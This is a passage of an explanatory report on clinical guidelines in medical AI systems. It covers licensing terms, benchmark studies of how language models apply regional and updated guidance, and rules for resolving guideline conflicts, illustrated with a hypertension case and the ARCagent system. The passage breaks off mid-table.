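
Developers may not be allowed to use the guidelines they choose. Most guidelines are free to read, but the issuers' terms for AI use are much stricter.

WHO is the most permissive of the large issuers. According to its *Copyright, Licensing and Permissions*, anyone can use material published under its standard Creative Commons licence for non-commercial purposes without asking permission. Anyone who adapts the material must release the result under the same or an equivalent licence. A university can therefore put WHO's obesity guideline into a free research tool, but a company that sells its chatbot has to ask WHO for permission.

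In the UK, people may reuse most of NICE's content free under an open licence, even commercially, but the licence excludes AI use. AI developers in the UK and abroad need NICE's written permission and a signed agreement, and NICE charges for international use. In a guide archived in May 2026, NICE set the overseas price at £40,000 a year, or £160,000 for a full four-year licence, and noted that its fees were under review. A large AI company could easily afford this, but it would be a serious expense for a hospital in a poorer country.

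Some of the conditions protect readers. NICE usually requires licensees to refresh stored guidance at least every seven days, and immediately if it asks. A system that complied would have kept the old tirzepatide recommendation for at most a week after it changed. The open licence also forbids changing the wording of a recommendation, and requires a notice that NICE prepares its guidance for the NHS in England and may update or withdraw it. The notice gives the region and warns that the guidance may be out of date, which are details that retrieval tends to lose.

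A NICE licence does not include the British National Formulary, the standard drug reference for British prescribers, which other organisations own. NICE's guidelines leave much of the safety detail to such references, so a developer needs another agreement to cover doses and contraindications properly.

The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) is stricter still. Its *End User License Agreement* bars anyone from using its guidelines to develop, test, train or support AI without its written agreement. On a plain reading, a doctor who pastes an NCCN page into a chatbot may be in breach. NCCN has also required written permission for links to any page except its homepage, so a system that cites an NCCN recommendation may not be allowed to link to it. The ASCO Post's *NCCN Guidelines to Be Integrated Into OpenEvidence Medical AI Platform* reports an agreement that lets OpenEvidence, a medical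 AI service for doctors, use the guidelines. Competitors without such an agreement have to answer cancer questions from other sources.

The law may allow uses of a guideline that its issuer's terms do not. NICE's open licence, for example, leaves exceptions such as fair dealing intact, and developers may argue that some uses need no licence. A cautious hospital is unlikely to rely on that argument, so its library will depend partly on which issuers will grant it a licence at a price it can afford.

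Users can't normally see which issuers are missing from a system's library. A doctor who asks about a cancer drug and gets an answer that doesn't mention NCCN may assume that NCCN has no relevant advice, when in fact the developer had no licence to use its guidelines. Publishing a list of the issuers in the library, with the date of each copy, would take little work and would prevent that mistake.

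## How language models perform when guidance differs by country or date

Even with a complete and current library, a model still has to apply the guidance that fits the patient's country and the date. In the most direct test of this, Google researchers looked for points on which two editions of the same medical reference disagree and asked Gemini models about them.

### Two editions of one reference

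Bergamaschi and colleagues used a Gemini model to find differences between the US and International editions of BMJ Best Practice on 82 topics. The model looked for differences in diagnostic thresholds, first-choice drugs, dose limits and reasons for surgery, and ignored differences in wording. It then turned each difference into a patient case with one correct answer for the United States and another for elsewhere, which produced 731 pairs.

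In one case, a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes has a 4.5% risk of heart disease and stroke over ten years. The US edition recommends a statin because American guidelines advise one for everyone with type 2 diabetes aged 40 to 75. The International edition follows NICE, which recommends offering statins routinely only at a risk of 10% or more, so it would not recommend one for her.

A second set of cases tests whether models keep up with new advice. The researchers compared the December 2025 and September 2026 US editions. The editors had revised 283 topics, and the clinical advice had changed in 140 of them. Those 140 topics yielded 630 cases.

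Seven Gemini models, from 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.8 Flash, wrote a management plan for each case. In the regional cases, the prompt stated where the patient was. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the plans from 1 (for example, an unsafe dose) to 4 (the reference's advice or an equally good alternative), and adherence was the share of plans that scored 4. The table gives averages over the seven models. Some of these averages are calculated from differences the researchers report.

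| What the model had | US cases | International cases | Newly updated US advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case alone | 69.2% | 58.1% | 70.9% |
| A web search | 68.8% | 62.3% | 75.5% |
| The correct edition | 82.4% | 77.0% | 85.9% |
| The wrong or outdated edition | Well below the case alone | Well below the case alone | Well below the case alone |

When given only the case, the models scored 11.1 points higher on US cases than on the matching International ones, even though the prompt named the region. Their mistakes could be hard to spot. Some plans told the patient to call 999 or used the British name for an intravenous fluid, but applied American thresholds for diagnosis or treatment. The British details would probably reassure a British reader that the plan followed local practice.

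The models adjusted their answers to the region some of the time. A model that always gave the American answer would score close to 100% on the US cases and close to zero on the others. The models' two averages add up to 127%, so they must have got both versions right in at least 27% of pairs.

Web search improved results only on International cases, which narrowed the gap to about 6.5 points. The researchers suggest that a single round of searching can miss recent revisions or turn up American and older sources that compete with the right one. Putting the correct edition of the guideline in the prompt helped much more, but nearly a quarter of the International plans still fell short.

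Models followed whatever edition they received, and with the wrong one they did worse than with no document at all. The researchers see an advantage in this, since a hospital can steer such a model towards local practice. But it also means that the model is unlikely to correct the error when a system retrieves the wrong document. The researchers never put both editions in the same prompt, so the experiment does not show what happens when a library holding both editions retrieves them together.

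### Why excerpts did better than whole entries

On a separate set of 3,200 US cases, models scored higher with condensed excerpts than with full entries. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.1% with the case alone, 92.4% with the whole correct entry and 96.2% with only the relevant section. The weakest model, 3.1 Flash Lite, gained more from the excerpt, scoring 71.6%, 77.5% and 86.1% under the same three conditions.

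Whole entries cover many kinds of patient, and models sometimes applied advice meant for a different kind. For example, one patient had back pain with weakness in the foot, which calls for an immediate MRI scan. The model usually ordered the scan when given the excerpt, but usually delayed it when given the whole entry, following the rule for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks.

Less often, excerpts caused the opposite mistake, and the model left out care the patient needed. For a patient with Crohn's disease and a draining fistula, the model ordered every test in the section on investigations but missed the antibiotics, which appear only in the section on treatment.

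The 96.2% is also a best case, because the researchers gave the model the section they had used to write the question. When the model had to choose the entries itself from a list of 354 titles, it scored 88.9% with whole entries and 91.3% with excerpts. Issaoui and colleagues found that the whole concussion guideline worked better than a selection from it, but the two results are compatible because their selection was a few separate recommendations, while Google's excerpts were complete sections. Cutting irrelevant text helps as long as it doesn't remove part of the answer.

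### How far to trust Google's figures

In this study, Gemini models wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers. The researchers tested no other company's models and none of Google's larger ones. Doctors rated 200 of the answers to US cases, and the Gemini grader gave the same score 89% of the time. But the researchers had tuned the grader's instructions on those same 200 cases, and no doctors checked its grades on the regional or updated cases.

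Both editions also come from one publisher. The International edition draws on American, British, European and other guidelines, so it is not the official advice of any country. A model that gave a German patient correct German advice could still lose marks.

Matching the reference is also an imperfect measure of good care, because the grading rewards thoroughness, which is easy for a language model. Nine primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 of the US cases and scored 50.5%, mainly because they left things out. More than half of the cases involved hospital or specialist care, and doctors tend to write short notes and spread tests over several visits. Their score rose to 70.0% after they saw an AI system's plan, though no comparison group revised its plans without AI.

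### Recognising, naming and applying a recommendation

CPGBench, a benchmark by Tan and colleagues, covers far more guidelines. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 documents published between 2015 and August 2025 by bodies in nine countries and regions and by two international organisations. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation in which a doctor applies it to a patient.

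The researchers tested the models on each conversation twice. In the first test, a model read the whole conversation and had to identify the recommendation and give the guideline's title. In the second, it read only up to the point just before the doctor applied the recommendation, then wrote the next reply. Another AI model judged whether that reply was consistent with the guideline. The results for four of the eight models show the range of performance.

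| Model | Recognised the recommendation | Named the guideline | Applied the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

Recognition is the easiest task because the advice is already in the conversation, and doing well at it is a poor guide to performance on the other tasks. Llama 3 8B recognised as many recommendations as GPT-5 but applied about a third as many. The gap between recognising and applying recommendations was wider for 6,632 recommendations where a delay or mistake could cause severe harm within hours or days. GPT-5 recognised 86.9% of these and applied 61.3%.

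How well models named their sources depended on who issued the guideline. Most did best with guidelines from Britain, the United States and WHO. GPT-5 outperformed the other models on guidelines from most regions but not mainland China, possibly because Chinese developers train their models on more Chinese guidelines. Four models named no guidelines from a small European society for disorders of gut movement. If a model can't identify the source of its advice, it can't warn the user that the advice was meant for another country.

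The scores for applying recommendations are probably too high in some cases and too low in others. The judge's ratings agreed substantially with those of clinicians, but the judge was sometimes lenient. For example, one guideline recommends a specific drug, tebentafusp, for a rare eye cancer. GPT-4o mentioned only that "newer therapies, like immunotherapy" might be an option, and the judge counted this as a match.

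Each conversation in the benchmark has only one right answer, the recommendation it was written around. A reply that follows an equally respectable guideline from another country counts as a failure if that guideline recommends something different. Some of the 37% that GPT-5 got wrong may therefore be conflicts between guidelines, which the benchmark cannot separate from plain mistakes.

CPGBench also can't show how models use expert consensus statements, because the researchers filtered them out. Clinicians checked other parts of the benchmark but not this filtering.

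Newer models would probably score higher, but Zeng and colleagues still found a similar gap between recognising and applying in GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When language stands in for location

Patients often don't mention which country they are in, so the model has to guess. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) tested whether the language of the question affects that guess. The imaginary patient was a 38-year-old with a two-week headache, increasingly blurred vision, morning nausea and spots in front of the eyes. These symptoms can have a harmless cause or be signs of raised pressure inside the skull.

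Wong described the patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each, and recorded how often the model advised going to an emergency room instead of booking a doctor's appointment. Wong then repeated the test, adding one sentence in the same language saying the patient was in the United States.

| Language | Emergency room, no location given | Emergency room, US location given |
|---|---|---|
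| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the symptoms as similarly severe in every language, between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10, so it seems to have understood them. It gave emergency advice 37% of the time when the Japanese text was translated into English, which suggests that a badly written Japanese prompt did not cause the difference. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo cut the rate from 30% to 7%, and placing the patient in Mumbai cut it to zero.

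Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and then applies that country's customs, such as going to a clinic first in Japan. This explains the first column well but not the second. If language mattered only as a clue to the country, all six languages should have had about the same rate once the country was stated. Instead, the rates ranged from 40% for English to 97%. Perhaps the model treats a patient who writes in Chinese and is in the United States as a visitor without a regular doctor, but the experiment did not test this.

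The study is small, with one model and one set of symptoms. Wong wrote the prompts without having native speakers or doctors check them, and had no doctors' answers to compare with. The results therefore can't establish which advice was best, but they show that a Hindi speaker and an English speaker in San Francisco could get different advice for the same symptoms. Neither would know why, because the model never mentioned location in its stated reasons.

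Professionals disagree about whether medical answers should be the same in every language. Bui and colleagues asked 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States about this. Anthropologists favoured adapting the answers to the culture, while medical professionals and language technology researchers were divided. American medical professionals leaned slightly towards adapting them, but German and Spanish ones did not.

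Part of this disagreement comes from using a question's language to infer the user's country. As Bui and colleagues point out, a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Asking where the user is, as Wong suggests, would settle which guidelines apply but not how to phrase the answer, and there is a good case for adapting the wording.

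### The pull towards American answers

When a question doesn't indicate a country, models tend to favour the American answer. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 44 factual questions in 12 languages. The questions had answers that vary by place, such as the legal drinking age, and didn't name a country. In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of replies, when coincidence alone would have produced 26%.

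In 17.5% of all replies, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one without being asked. In 6.5%, it gave the American answer instead of the local one. Models showed a stronger American bias after developers trained them to follow instructions.

These questions were general, not medical, so they are weak evidence of how often a medical answer would be wrong. But together with Google's results, they suggest two separate problems. A model may guess the wrong country, which a developer can fix by asking where the user is. It may also know less about medicine in other countries, which would explain why Gemini did worse on International cases even when the prompt stated the region. Better documents would help with the second problem.

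Tests of language models can have an American bias. Bui and colleagues describe work by Dey and others (2025) on a chatbot that answers Indian women's questions about sexual and reproductive health in local languages. When the researchers scored it with HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations and marking criteria, the chatbot lost marks for dietary advice that didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States and for breastfeeding advice that left out American federal law. Tuning the chatbot to score better would have made it less useful to the women it was for.

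### Contradictory documents in one prompt

A system that searches a large collection may give a language model documents that contradict each other. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much this harms the model's answers. They took patient leaflets for 1,476 medicines from Australia's drug regulator and turned the leaflets' headings into six questions per medicine, such as whether it has side effects. They used the leaflets as the source of correct answers. The contradictory documents were summaries of research papers published between 1975 and 2025.

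For each question, a program collected up to 20 summaries from different years, and another program estimated how strongly each one contradicted the rest. In separate rounds, five models answered from the five summaries that best matched the question, the five most contradictory and the five least contradictory. The researchers scored each answer by its similarity to the leaflet, using the number of shared words and other measures.

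Every model scored lower with the most contradictory summaries than with the best matches. Javadi and colleagues put the average fall in shared words at 18.2%, but the scores they list for each model work out to about 13%. Scores also fell by about 9% with the least contradictory summaries, so most of the fall seems to have come from replacing the best matches with less relevant documents, and only a little from contradiction.

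The result doesn't show that contradiction is harmless, because shared words are a crude measure of a medical answer. "Take with food" and "do not take with food" share most of their words but give opposite instructions. No clinician judged the answers, and the models were small. One version of Gemma had only 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while large models have hundreds of billions. The study gives reasonable grounds for not selecting documents by similarity to the question alone, but it is weak evidence about how today's leading models handle a real disagreement.

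### Superseded advice

Contradictions between old and new editions have received more attention. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early benchmark, DriftMedQA. It pairs each of 195 current recommendations on diabetes and HIV with an invented "outdated" version and uses them in 4,290 patient scenarios. Seven models, most of them from 2024, had to accept the current advice and reject the outdated version.

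GPT-4o accepted 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 92% and rejected 28%. Both models accepted most of the advice, whether current or outdated. A model that accepted everything would have scored 50% overall, and GPT-4o, the best of the seven, scored 65%. When given the current guideline, the models accepted more of the current advice, but two small models rejected less of the outdated advice.

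DriftMedQA is now mainly of historical interest, partly because the models it tested are old and partly because no issuing body published the outdated advice it used. A newer benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, uses real guideline revisions. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, searched a public archive of medical papers for successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic. They found 721 clear changes and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. The options were the current advice, the superseded advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

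GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the superseded advice 15% of the time. That is better than agreeing with both, though the two tests are too different to compare directly. Scores declined gradually for more recent guidelines instead of dropping at the date when each model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer advice appears less often in training text because other authors have had less time to cite it. If so, a model cannot be assumed to know a guideline issued shortly before that date.

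The researchers also asked the models what the superseded guidelines had recommended. The models were far less accurate, scoring between a quarter and just over half of what they scored on current advice. Most patients never need to know old recommendations, but researchers reading old records do, as do courts deciding whether a doctor met the standard of the time.

In a harder test, the models had to say whether they agreed with the old and the new recommendation for each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new at about the right year in only 4% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no consistent pattern. The percentages imply a sample of about 55 changes. The standard is strict, because a couple of stray answers among the 54 for each change could break the pattern. The results still suggest that asking a model when advice changed is a bad idea unless it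 can look up the guidelines.

Looking up guidelines had mixed results. One set of search tools raised GPT-5's score on current advice by 5.6 points, and another lowered it by about 3. In one failure that Guan and colleagues traced, the system had found the correct guideline and put it in the prompt, but a web search then added other documents and the model answered incorrectly. They attribute the error to the conflict between the documents. Google similarly found that providing only the correct edition raised scores on newly updated advice by 15 points, while an open web search raised them by less than 5.

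### Whether models weigh certainty and authority

When two documents disagree, a careful reader checks who issued each one and how good its evidence is. To do the same, a model must be able to judge evidence. Wang and Chen (2025) tested this ability in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, using the summaries of 8,533 systematic reviews from Cochrane, an international network that specialises in such reviews.

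GPT-5 answered each review's question from memory and labelled the quality of the evidence on a five-part scale. It got 68% of the answers right but only 39% of the quality labels. When a review concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to answer, GPT-5 gave this answer only 37% of the time and otherwise gave a yes or no that the review did not support. GPT-4o had written the answer key from the reviews' summaries, and a manual check of 100 items found 86 fully consistent, so some of GPT-5's apparent mistakes are errors in the key.

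Models did better at ranking recommendations by quality of evidence. GPT-4o mini scored the American Heart Association's recommendations for quality of evidence on a scale of 1 to 5. Those with level A evidence averaged just over 4, and those based on limited data or expert opinion averaged between 3.6 and 3.8. The order is right, but a user would hardly notice such a small difference.

GPT-5 also did better on widely cited reviews. It answered 79% of questions correctly when the review had more than 100 citations, and 59% when it had fewer than ten. A model working from memory may therefore favour widely cited evidence, even when a less cited review is newer or better.

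Wang and Chen cite a test by Wan and others (2024) in which models answering controversial questions tended to choose between sources by how closely each matched the question rather than by deeper reasoning. *CLEAR* (2026) describes this problem in medicine as reasoning over sources that differ in coverage, timeliness, authority and reliability.

None of the experiments above isolates the effect of the evidence's certainty or the issuer's authority. In Google's study the wrong edition was supplied without the correct one, and in the Australian study the documents were research summaries without grades or official issuers. ARCagent, the system built around the ME/CFS dispute, deals with a real disagreement between two official bodies, NICE and IQWiG, but they differ in so many ways that an answer favouring one wouldn't show why that body was favoured.

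A cleaner test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give a model two conflicting recommendations and change only the labels, moving "high certainty" from one to the other or swapping WHO's name with that of an unknown panel. If the answer stays the same after the certainty labels change places, the labels aren't affecting it. If the answer follows WHO's name even when the patient is in England and the other document is a NICE appraisal, the model is giving weight to the wrong kind of authority.

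## Rules for answering when guidelines conflict

Language models mostly follow whichever document they are given, so developers whose system holds several guidelines have to decide in advance what it should do when the guidelines conflict. Only a few rules are plausible, and each gives a sensible answer for some patients. Applying them all to the same patient makes their weaknesses easier to see.

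### One man and six guidelines

Bergamaschi and colleagues used the case of a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure to show how a new edition of a guideline can change the right answer. Suppose his reading is 134/84, where the first number is the pressure when the heart contracts (systolic) and the second is the pressure between beats (diastolic). He has an 8.4% chance of developing cardiovascular disease, such as a heart attack or stroke, within ten years. He has no diabetes, kidney disease or history of heart trouble, and he wants to know whether to start medication.

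The American answer changed in 2025. *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline-at-a-Glance* (Gulati, Moore and Cibotti-Sun, 2025) compares the old and new rules. Under the 2017 guideline he had stage 1 hypertension, but people in that range needed a drug only if their ten-year risk was at least 10%. His was 8.1% on the calculator used at the time, so he would have received lifestyle advice and another check within three to six months.

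Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues (2025) wrote the replacement, a guideline on high blood pressure in adults, on behalf of the ACC, the AHA and eleven other organisations. It estimates risk with a new calculator called PREVENT and sets the threshold for drug treatment at 7.5%. His risk is 8.4%, so he should start a drug straight away, alongside the lifestyle changes.

A man with a risk of 7% would now get a drug too, but later. As one of its main points, the American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025) says that people below 7.5% should start medication if three to six months of lifestyle changes fail to bring them below 130/80. The 2017 guideline did not recommend a drug for people at low risk until they reached 140/90. For people in this man's blood pressure range, the risk score now mostly determines when they start a drug rather than whether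 they do.

Other bodies do not consider him to have hypertension. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) kept the definition at 140/90 and put readings of 120–139 over 70–89 in a new category, "elevated". PCRonline's *A review of the 2024 ESC Guidelines on elevated blood pressure* notes that some people in that category may still need a drug because their risk is high. Medicom's *Guidelines for the management of elevated blood pressure and hypertension*, a conference report, gives the cut-off as a 10% risk on SCORE2, a European calculator.

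Gulati and colleagues' comparison of the American and European guidelines quotes the European drug rule only as it applies to people with pre-diabetes or obesity. A system that retrieved the comparison but not the European guideline could wrongly conclude that the rule doesn't cover a slim man.

NICE's *Hypertension in adults* (2019) also sets the threshold at 140/90. Below that, it recommends measuring blood pressure at least every five years and considering more frequent checks for people close to the threshold. In February 2026 NICE added advice on healthy living for people with raised blood pressure but no diagnosis of hypertension, which applies to this man.

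WHO's 2021 guideline on blood pressure drugs recommends them at 140/90 or above. It conditionally suggests them at a systolic pressure of 130 to 139 for people with diabetes, kidney disease or high cardiovascular risk. On WHO's risk charts, 20% usually counts as high, so he almost certainly wouldn't qualify.

In November 2022, China's national cardiovascular centre and several medical societies published a guideline that lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. Within days, the National Health Commission announced that the national definition had not changed and that guidelines from societies and experts were not national diagnostic standards. The main Chinese guideline, revised in 2024, kept 140/90. A system holding only the 2022 document would classify patients with readings between the two thresholds as hypertensive, contrary to the national definition.

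| Guideline | Name for 134/84 | Advice for this man |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2017 (superseded) | Stage 1 hypertension | Lifestyle changes, another check in 3–6 months |
| US, 2025 | Stage 1 hypertension | Lifestyle changes and a drug now |
| European Society of Cardiology, 2024 | Elevated | Lifestyle changes; a drug within about 3 months if his SCORE2 risk is 10% or more |
| NICE, updated 2026 | No hypertension | Healthy-living advice, further checks |
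| WHO, 2021 | No hypertension | No drug unless his risk is high |
| China, 2024 | High-normal | Lifestyle changes; drugs only at high risk |

The labels have also changed over time. According to *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time*, American guidelines introduced a "high-normal" category in 1993 that would have included his blood pressure. They replaced it with "prehypertension" in 2003, and in 2017 they classified his blood pressure as hypertension. A language model's training text contains all three labels, usually without dates.

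### What the 8.4% means

The man's 8.4% and the European threshold of 10% come from different calculators, so a system would be wrong to compare them and conclude that he falls short.

*Updates in the 2025 AHA/ACC Hypertension Guideline* describes how PREVENT differs from its American predecessor. The older calculator covered diseases of clogged arteries, mainly heart attacks and strokes, in people aged 40 to 79. PREVENT adds heart failure, starts at age 30 and takes account of kidney function. SCORE2 and QRISK, the British calculator, use different data, so nobody can convert the man's American score into a European or British one. Jones and colleagues describe PREVENT as validated for American adults.

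According to Jones and colleagues, 7.5% on PREVENT is roughly equivalent to 10% on the old calculator, so the change from 10% to 7.5% hardly lowers the threshold, although Bergamaschi and colleagues describe it as lower. PREVENT usually gives smaller numbers than the old calculator, but this man scores slightly higher on it, so the two editions give him different advice. For a more typical patient near the threshold, they would agree on whether to start a drug at once.

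NICE's 10% threshold also applies only to people who already have hypertension by NICE's definition, so NICE would not recommend drug treatment for this man even if his QRISK score were 12%.

Jones and colleagues cite an analysis of 344,716 people in 48 trials, in which each 5-point reduction in systolic pressure cut cardiovascular events by 9% (interval 6% to 11%) among people with no earlier cardiovascular disease. Of 1,000 men with his risk, 84 would have an event within ten years. A drug that lowered their systolic pressure by 5 points would prevent about eight of these events, or between five and nine across the interval. This estimate is rough because it ignores differences between the trials and ten years of ordinary life, and a drug might lower his pressure by more or less than 5 points.

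On the other side, in trials of lower blood pressure targets, one extra person had abnormally low pressure for every 508 treated. The patient would also have to take a daily pill and have blood tests. Sensible people could decide either way, which is probably a large part of why careful panels still disagree.

NICE also considers cost. Its *Rationale and impact* describes an economic model in which drug treatment of stage 1 hypertension was cost-effective for a 60-year-old at 10% risk, with some uncertainty at around 5%. But NICE's stage 1 begins at 140/90, so the model did not cover people like this man. NICE makes no drug recommendation for him, but this doesn't mean it found that drugs wouldn't help.

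### What each rule would answer

Suppose now that the man lives in Ohio, or alternatively in Leeds, and that the system holds all six guidelines.

| Rule | Answer in Ohio | Answer in Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking, with WHO first | Lifestyle changes | Lifestyle changes |
| Match the patient's jurisdiction | A drug now | Healthy-living advice, further checks |
| Newest document | Healthy-living advice, further checks | Healthy-living advice, further checks |
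| Highest certainty | A drug now | A drug now |
| Majority of current guidelines | Lifestyle changes | Lifestyle changes |
| Show every position | Five positions | Five positions |
| Ask for missing facts | Questions first | Questions first |
| Defer to the clinician | See a doctor | See a doctor |

Matching the guideline to the patient's jurisdiction is the best single rule, because only it gives each man the advice his own doctor is likely to follow. The system can apply it only if it knows where the patient is. Wong's experiment suggests that language is a poor guide to location, so the system should ask.

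The rule also fails where one country has conflicting guidelines, as in China in 2022 or in the dispute over American childhood vaccines. In a country with no guideline of its own, the rule needs a fallback, usually WHO guidance. A local guideline also partly reflects what the local health service will provide, so a man in Leeds who asks whether a drug would lower his risk of a stroke should not be told that it wouldn't just because the guideline doesn't recommend it.

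The answer from a fixed ranking depends on who is at the top. Moving the American societies above WHO would change the answer in both cities from lifestyle changes to a drug, with no change in the evidence or the patient. Rankings are still useful for deciding what enters the library, because they keep out clinics' sales pages, but they are much less useful for choosing between two respectable bodies.

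**Newest first** would rank NICE's guideline above the American one from August 2025, because NICE added healthy-living advice in February 2026. But NICE last reviewed the evidence for its drug recommendations for people without cardiovascular disease in 2019, and its advice on rechecking people below the threshold dates from 2011. The literature search for the American guideline (Jones and colleagues) ran to June 2024. If a system must compare dates, it should use the dates of the evidence searches.

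The rule works well within a single issuer, since the 2025 American guideline explicitly replaces the 2017 one. But the new document still contains the old advice, in a table that lists the 2017 and 2025 recommendations side by side. A program that splits this table badly could store the 10% rule as a 2025 recommendation.

Choosing the recommendation with the highest certainty favours the American guideline, which grades its drug recommendation for his systolic pressure class 1, level A. NICE doesn't grade its recommendations this way, so the rule would reject its advice for lack of a grade. More generally, the rule will tend to favour whichever body recommends doing something. Guidelines that would leave this man untreated mostly do so by not mentioning drugs at his level of pressure, and an omission has no grade.

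Grades also need careful reading. For his diastolic pressure of 84, the same guideline gives the same class 1 recommendation on only limited data (level C-LD), because no trial has enrolled people solely for a diastolic pressure of 80 or more. The class 1 recommendation for people below 7.5% relies partly on a trial that measured progression to higher blood pressure and thickening of the heart muscle. The European Society of Cardiology's *2024 ESC Clinical Practice Guidelines for the management of elevated blood pressure* (2024) requires proof that a drug benefits cardiovascular disease itself before recommending it as Class I, so the European panel could not give that advice a Class I on that trial alone.

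The result of a majority vote depends on whether the system counts guidelines or organisations. Only one of the five current guidelines, the American one, recommends starting the man on a drug today, so counting guidelines gives four to one against it. But thirteen organisations put their names to the American guideline, so counting organisations would favour the drug by a wide margin. Neither count measures independent judgement, because the panels read many of the same trials. The system also has to exclude the superseded 2017 guideline before it counts.

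Showing every position, as Tung's urology system did, is honest and suits a specialist. But five positions with four risk calculators are too many for most patients, and a plain list suggests that all five apply equally to a man in Ohio.

Asking for missing facts can resolve a conflict. If his average over several visits turned out to be 128/78, none of the five guidelines would recommend a drug. If it were 142/92, the American and European guidelines would recommend one whatever his risk, and NICE would have his doctor consider one because he is under 60. If he had diabetes, the American guideline would recommend a drug at 134/84 regardless of his score. It also matters whether he took the reading at home, because NICE's threshold for home readings is an average of 135/85, only just above 134/84.

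But people who ask a chatbot a short question don't want a long questionnaire, so a system should ask only for facts that could change its answer. For this man, those are his country, whether the reading is an average, and whether he has any of the conditions that raise his risk.

Deferring to the clinician does little harm in this case, because the patient needs a prescription anyway and a reading of 134/84 is not urgent. But his doctor has to reconcile the same six documents, so a bare "ask your doctor" doesn't help resolve the conflict. It also doesn't answer the question when the person asking is the doctor.

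### Research on conflicting sources

Researchers outside medicine have worked on the same problem, because any system that searches the web retrieves documents that disagree. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues at Google (2025) argue that the right response depends on the type of conflict. They distinguish five situations that can arise among retrieved documents and describe what a good answer would do in each.

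| Situation | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| No conflict | Answers directly |
| Documents that complement each other | Combines them |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | Presents the debate neutrally |
| Outdated information | Prefers the newer document |
| Misinformation | Ignores the false document |

In tests, models often handled conflicts badly, but they did better when the prompt told them to identify the type of conflict before answering. This is encouraging for medicine because it suggests that the step is worth adding even without a new model.

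The scheme has no category for two guidelines that are each right in their own country, as those from NICE and the American societies usually are. A model using the scheme might present them as a debate between experts. That would be partly true, but it wouldn't tell the man in Leeds which guideline his doctor follows, the most useful fact for him.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested another approach, giving each retrieved document to a separate copy of a model. Each copy answered from its own document, then revised its answer over several rounds in response to the others' answers. Another copy combined the results, keeping several answers if the question had more than one correct one and dropping those that seemed to come from false documents. This did better than ordinary retrieval on tests that mixed ambiguous questions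 with misinformation.

For guidelines, the most useful part is probably giving each document its own reader, so that every issuer's position reaches the final step, as in Tung's system. Debate seems less useful. It can expose a false claim, but a copy reading the NICE guideline and a copy reading an American one can't learn from each other where the patient lives or how he feels about daily pills. Debate could even do harm if the copies converge on one answer and reject the local guideline. It also multiplies the computation needed for each answer, and both papers tested models that are now old.

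### ARCagent and its conflict registry

In ARCagent, which Chen built for questions about ME/CFS, a person has already recorded disagreements in a conflict registry, so the model doesn't have to detect them while it writes.

The library holds 1,706 passages from ten sources. More than half come from one 2015 American report, with 214 from NICE and 58 from IQWiG. Each passage is labelled with its source, its topic and whether it belongs to a known conflict. The registry records which way each guideline leans on four conflicts: exercise therapy (GET), cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the criteria for diagnosis, and the name of the illness. The registry is a plain text file, so a clinical specialist can edit it without retraining the model or rebuilding the search index.

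When a question comes in, the system first checks it for 13 features, such as whether it concerns sleep, pain or diagnosis. It then scores each passage with the sum

score = text match + topic boost + structure bonus + conflict adjustment.

The text match comes from BM25, the keyword method that Lewis and colleagues also used. The topic boost favours passages on the question's subject and is largest for post-exertional malaise, at 5 points. The structure bonus favours passages whose layout suits the question. The conflict adjustment is +1 if the question involves a registered conflict and −2 if it doesn't.

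The system uses lists of trigger phrases to decide which of these applies. The lists include everyday wording, so "can I exercise with ME/CFS" should bring up the exercise conflict as reliably as the name of the therapy does. The system keeps at most six passages, with no more than two from any source, so one long guideline cannot fill the prompt.

If a trigger fires, the program looks up the sources of the retrieved passages in the registry. If the sources take different positions, it adds an instruction to the prompt for the model to describe the disagreement and attribute each position to its source. If they agree, it adds a note saying so.

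An example with invented numbers shows how strong the adjustment is. Suppose the text match runs from 0 to 1, and a NICE passage on exercise scores 0.8 and gets the 5-point boost. Its total is 6.8 with a trigger and 3.8 without one. An uncontested passage on the same topic with a weak match of 0.3 scores 5.3 either way, so missing one trigger phrase is enough to rank the better match below the weaker one.

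Chen tested the system on 1,200 questions in eight categories, one of which covered conflicts between guidelines. Chen used a small AI model to score each answer by how many of the expected points it covered. Three medical graduate students also rated 50 question-and-answer pairs without knowing which system had written the answers.

| System | AI judge, all questions | AI judge, conflict questions | Human raters |
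|---|---|---|---|
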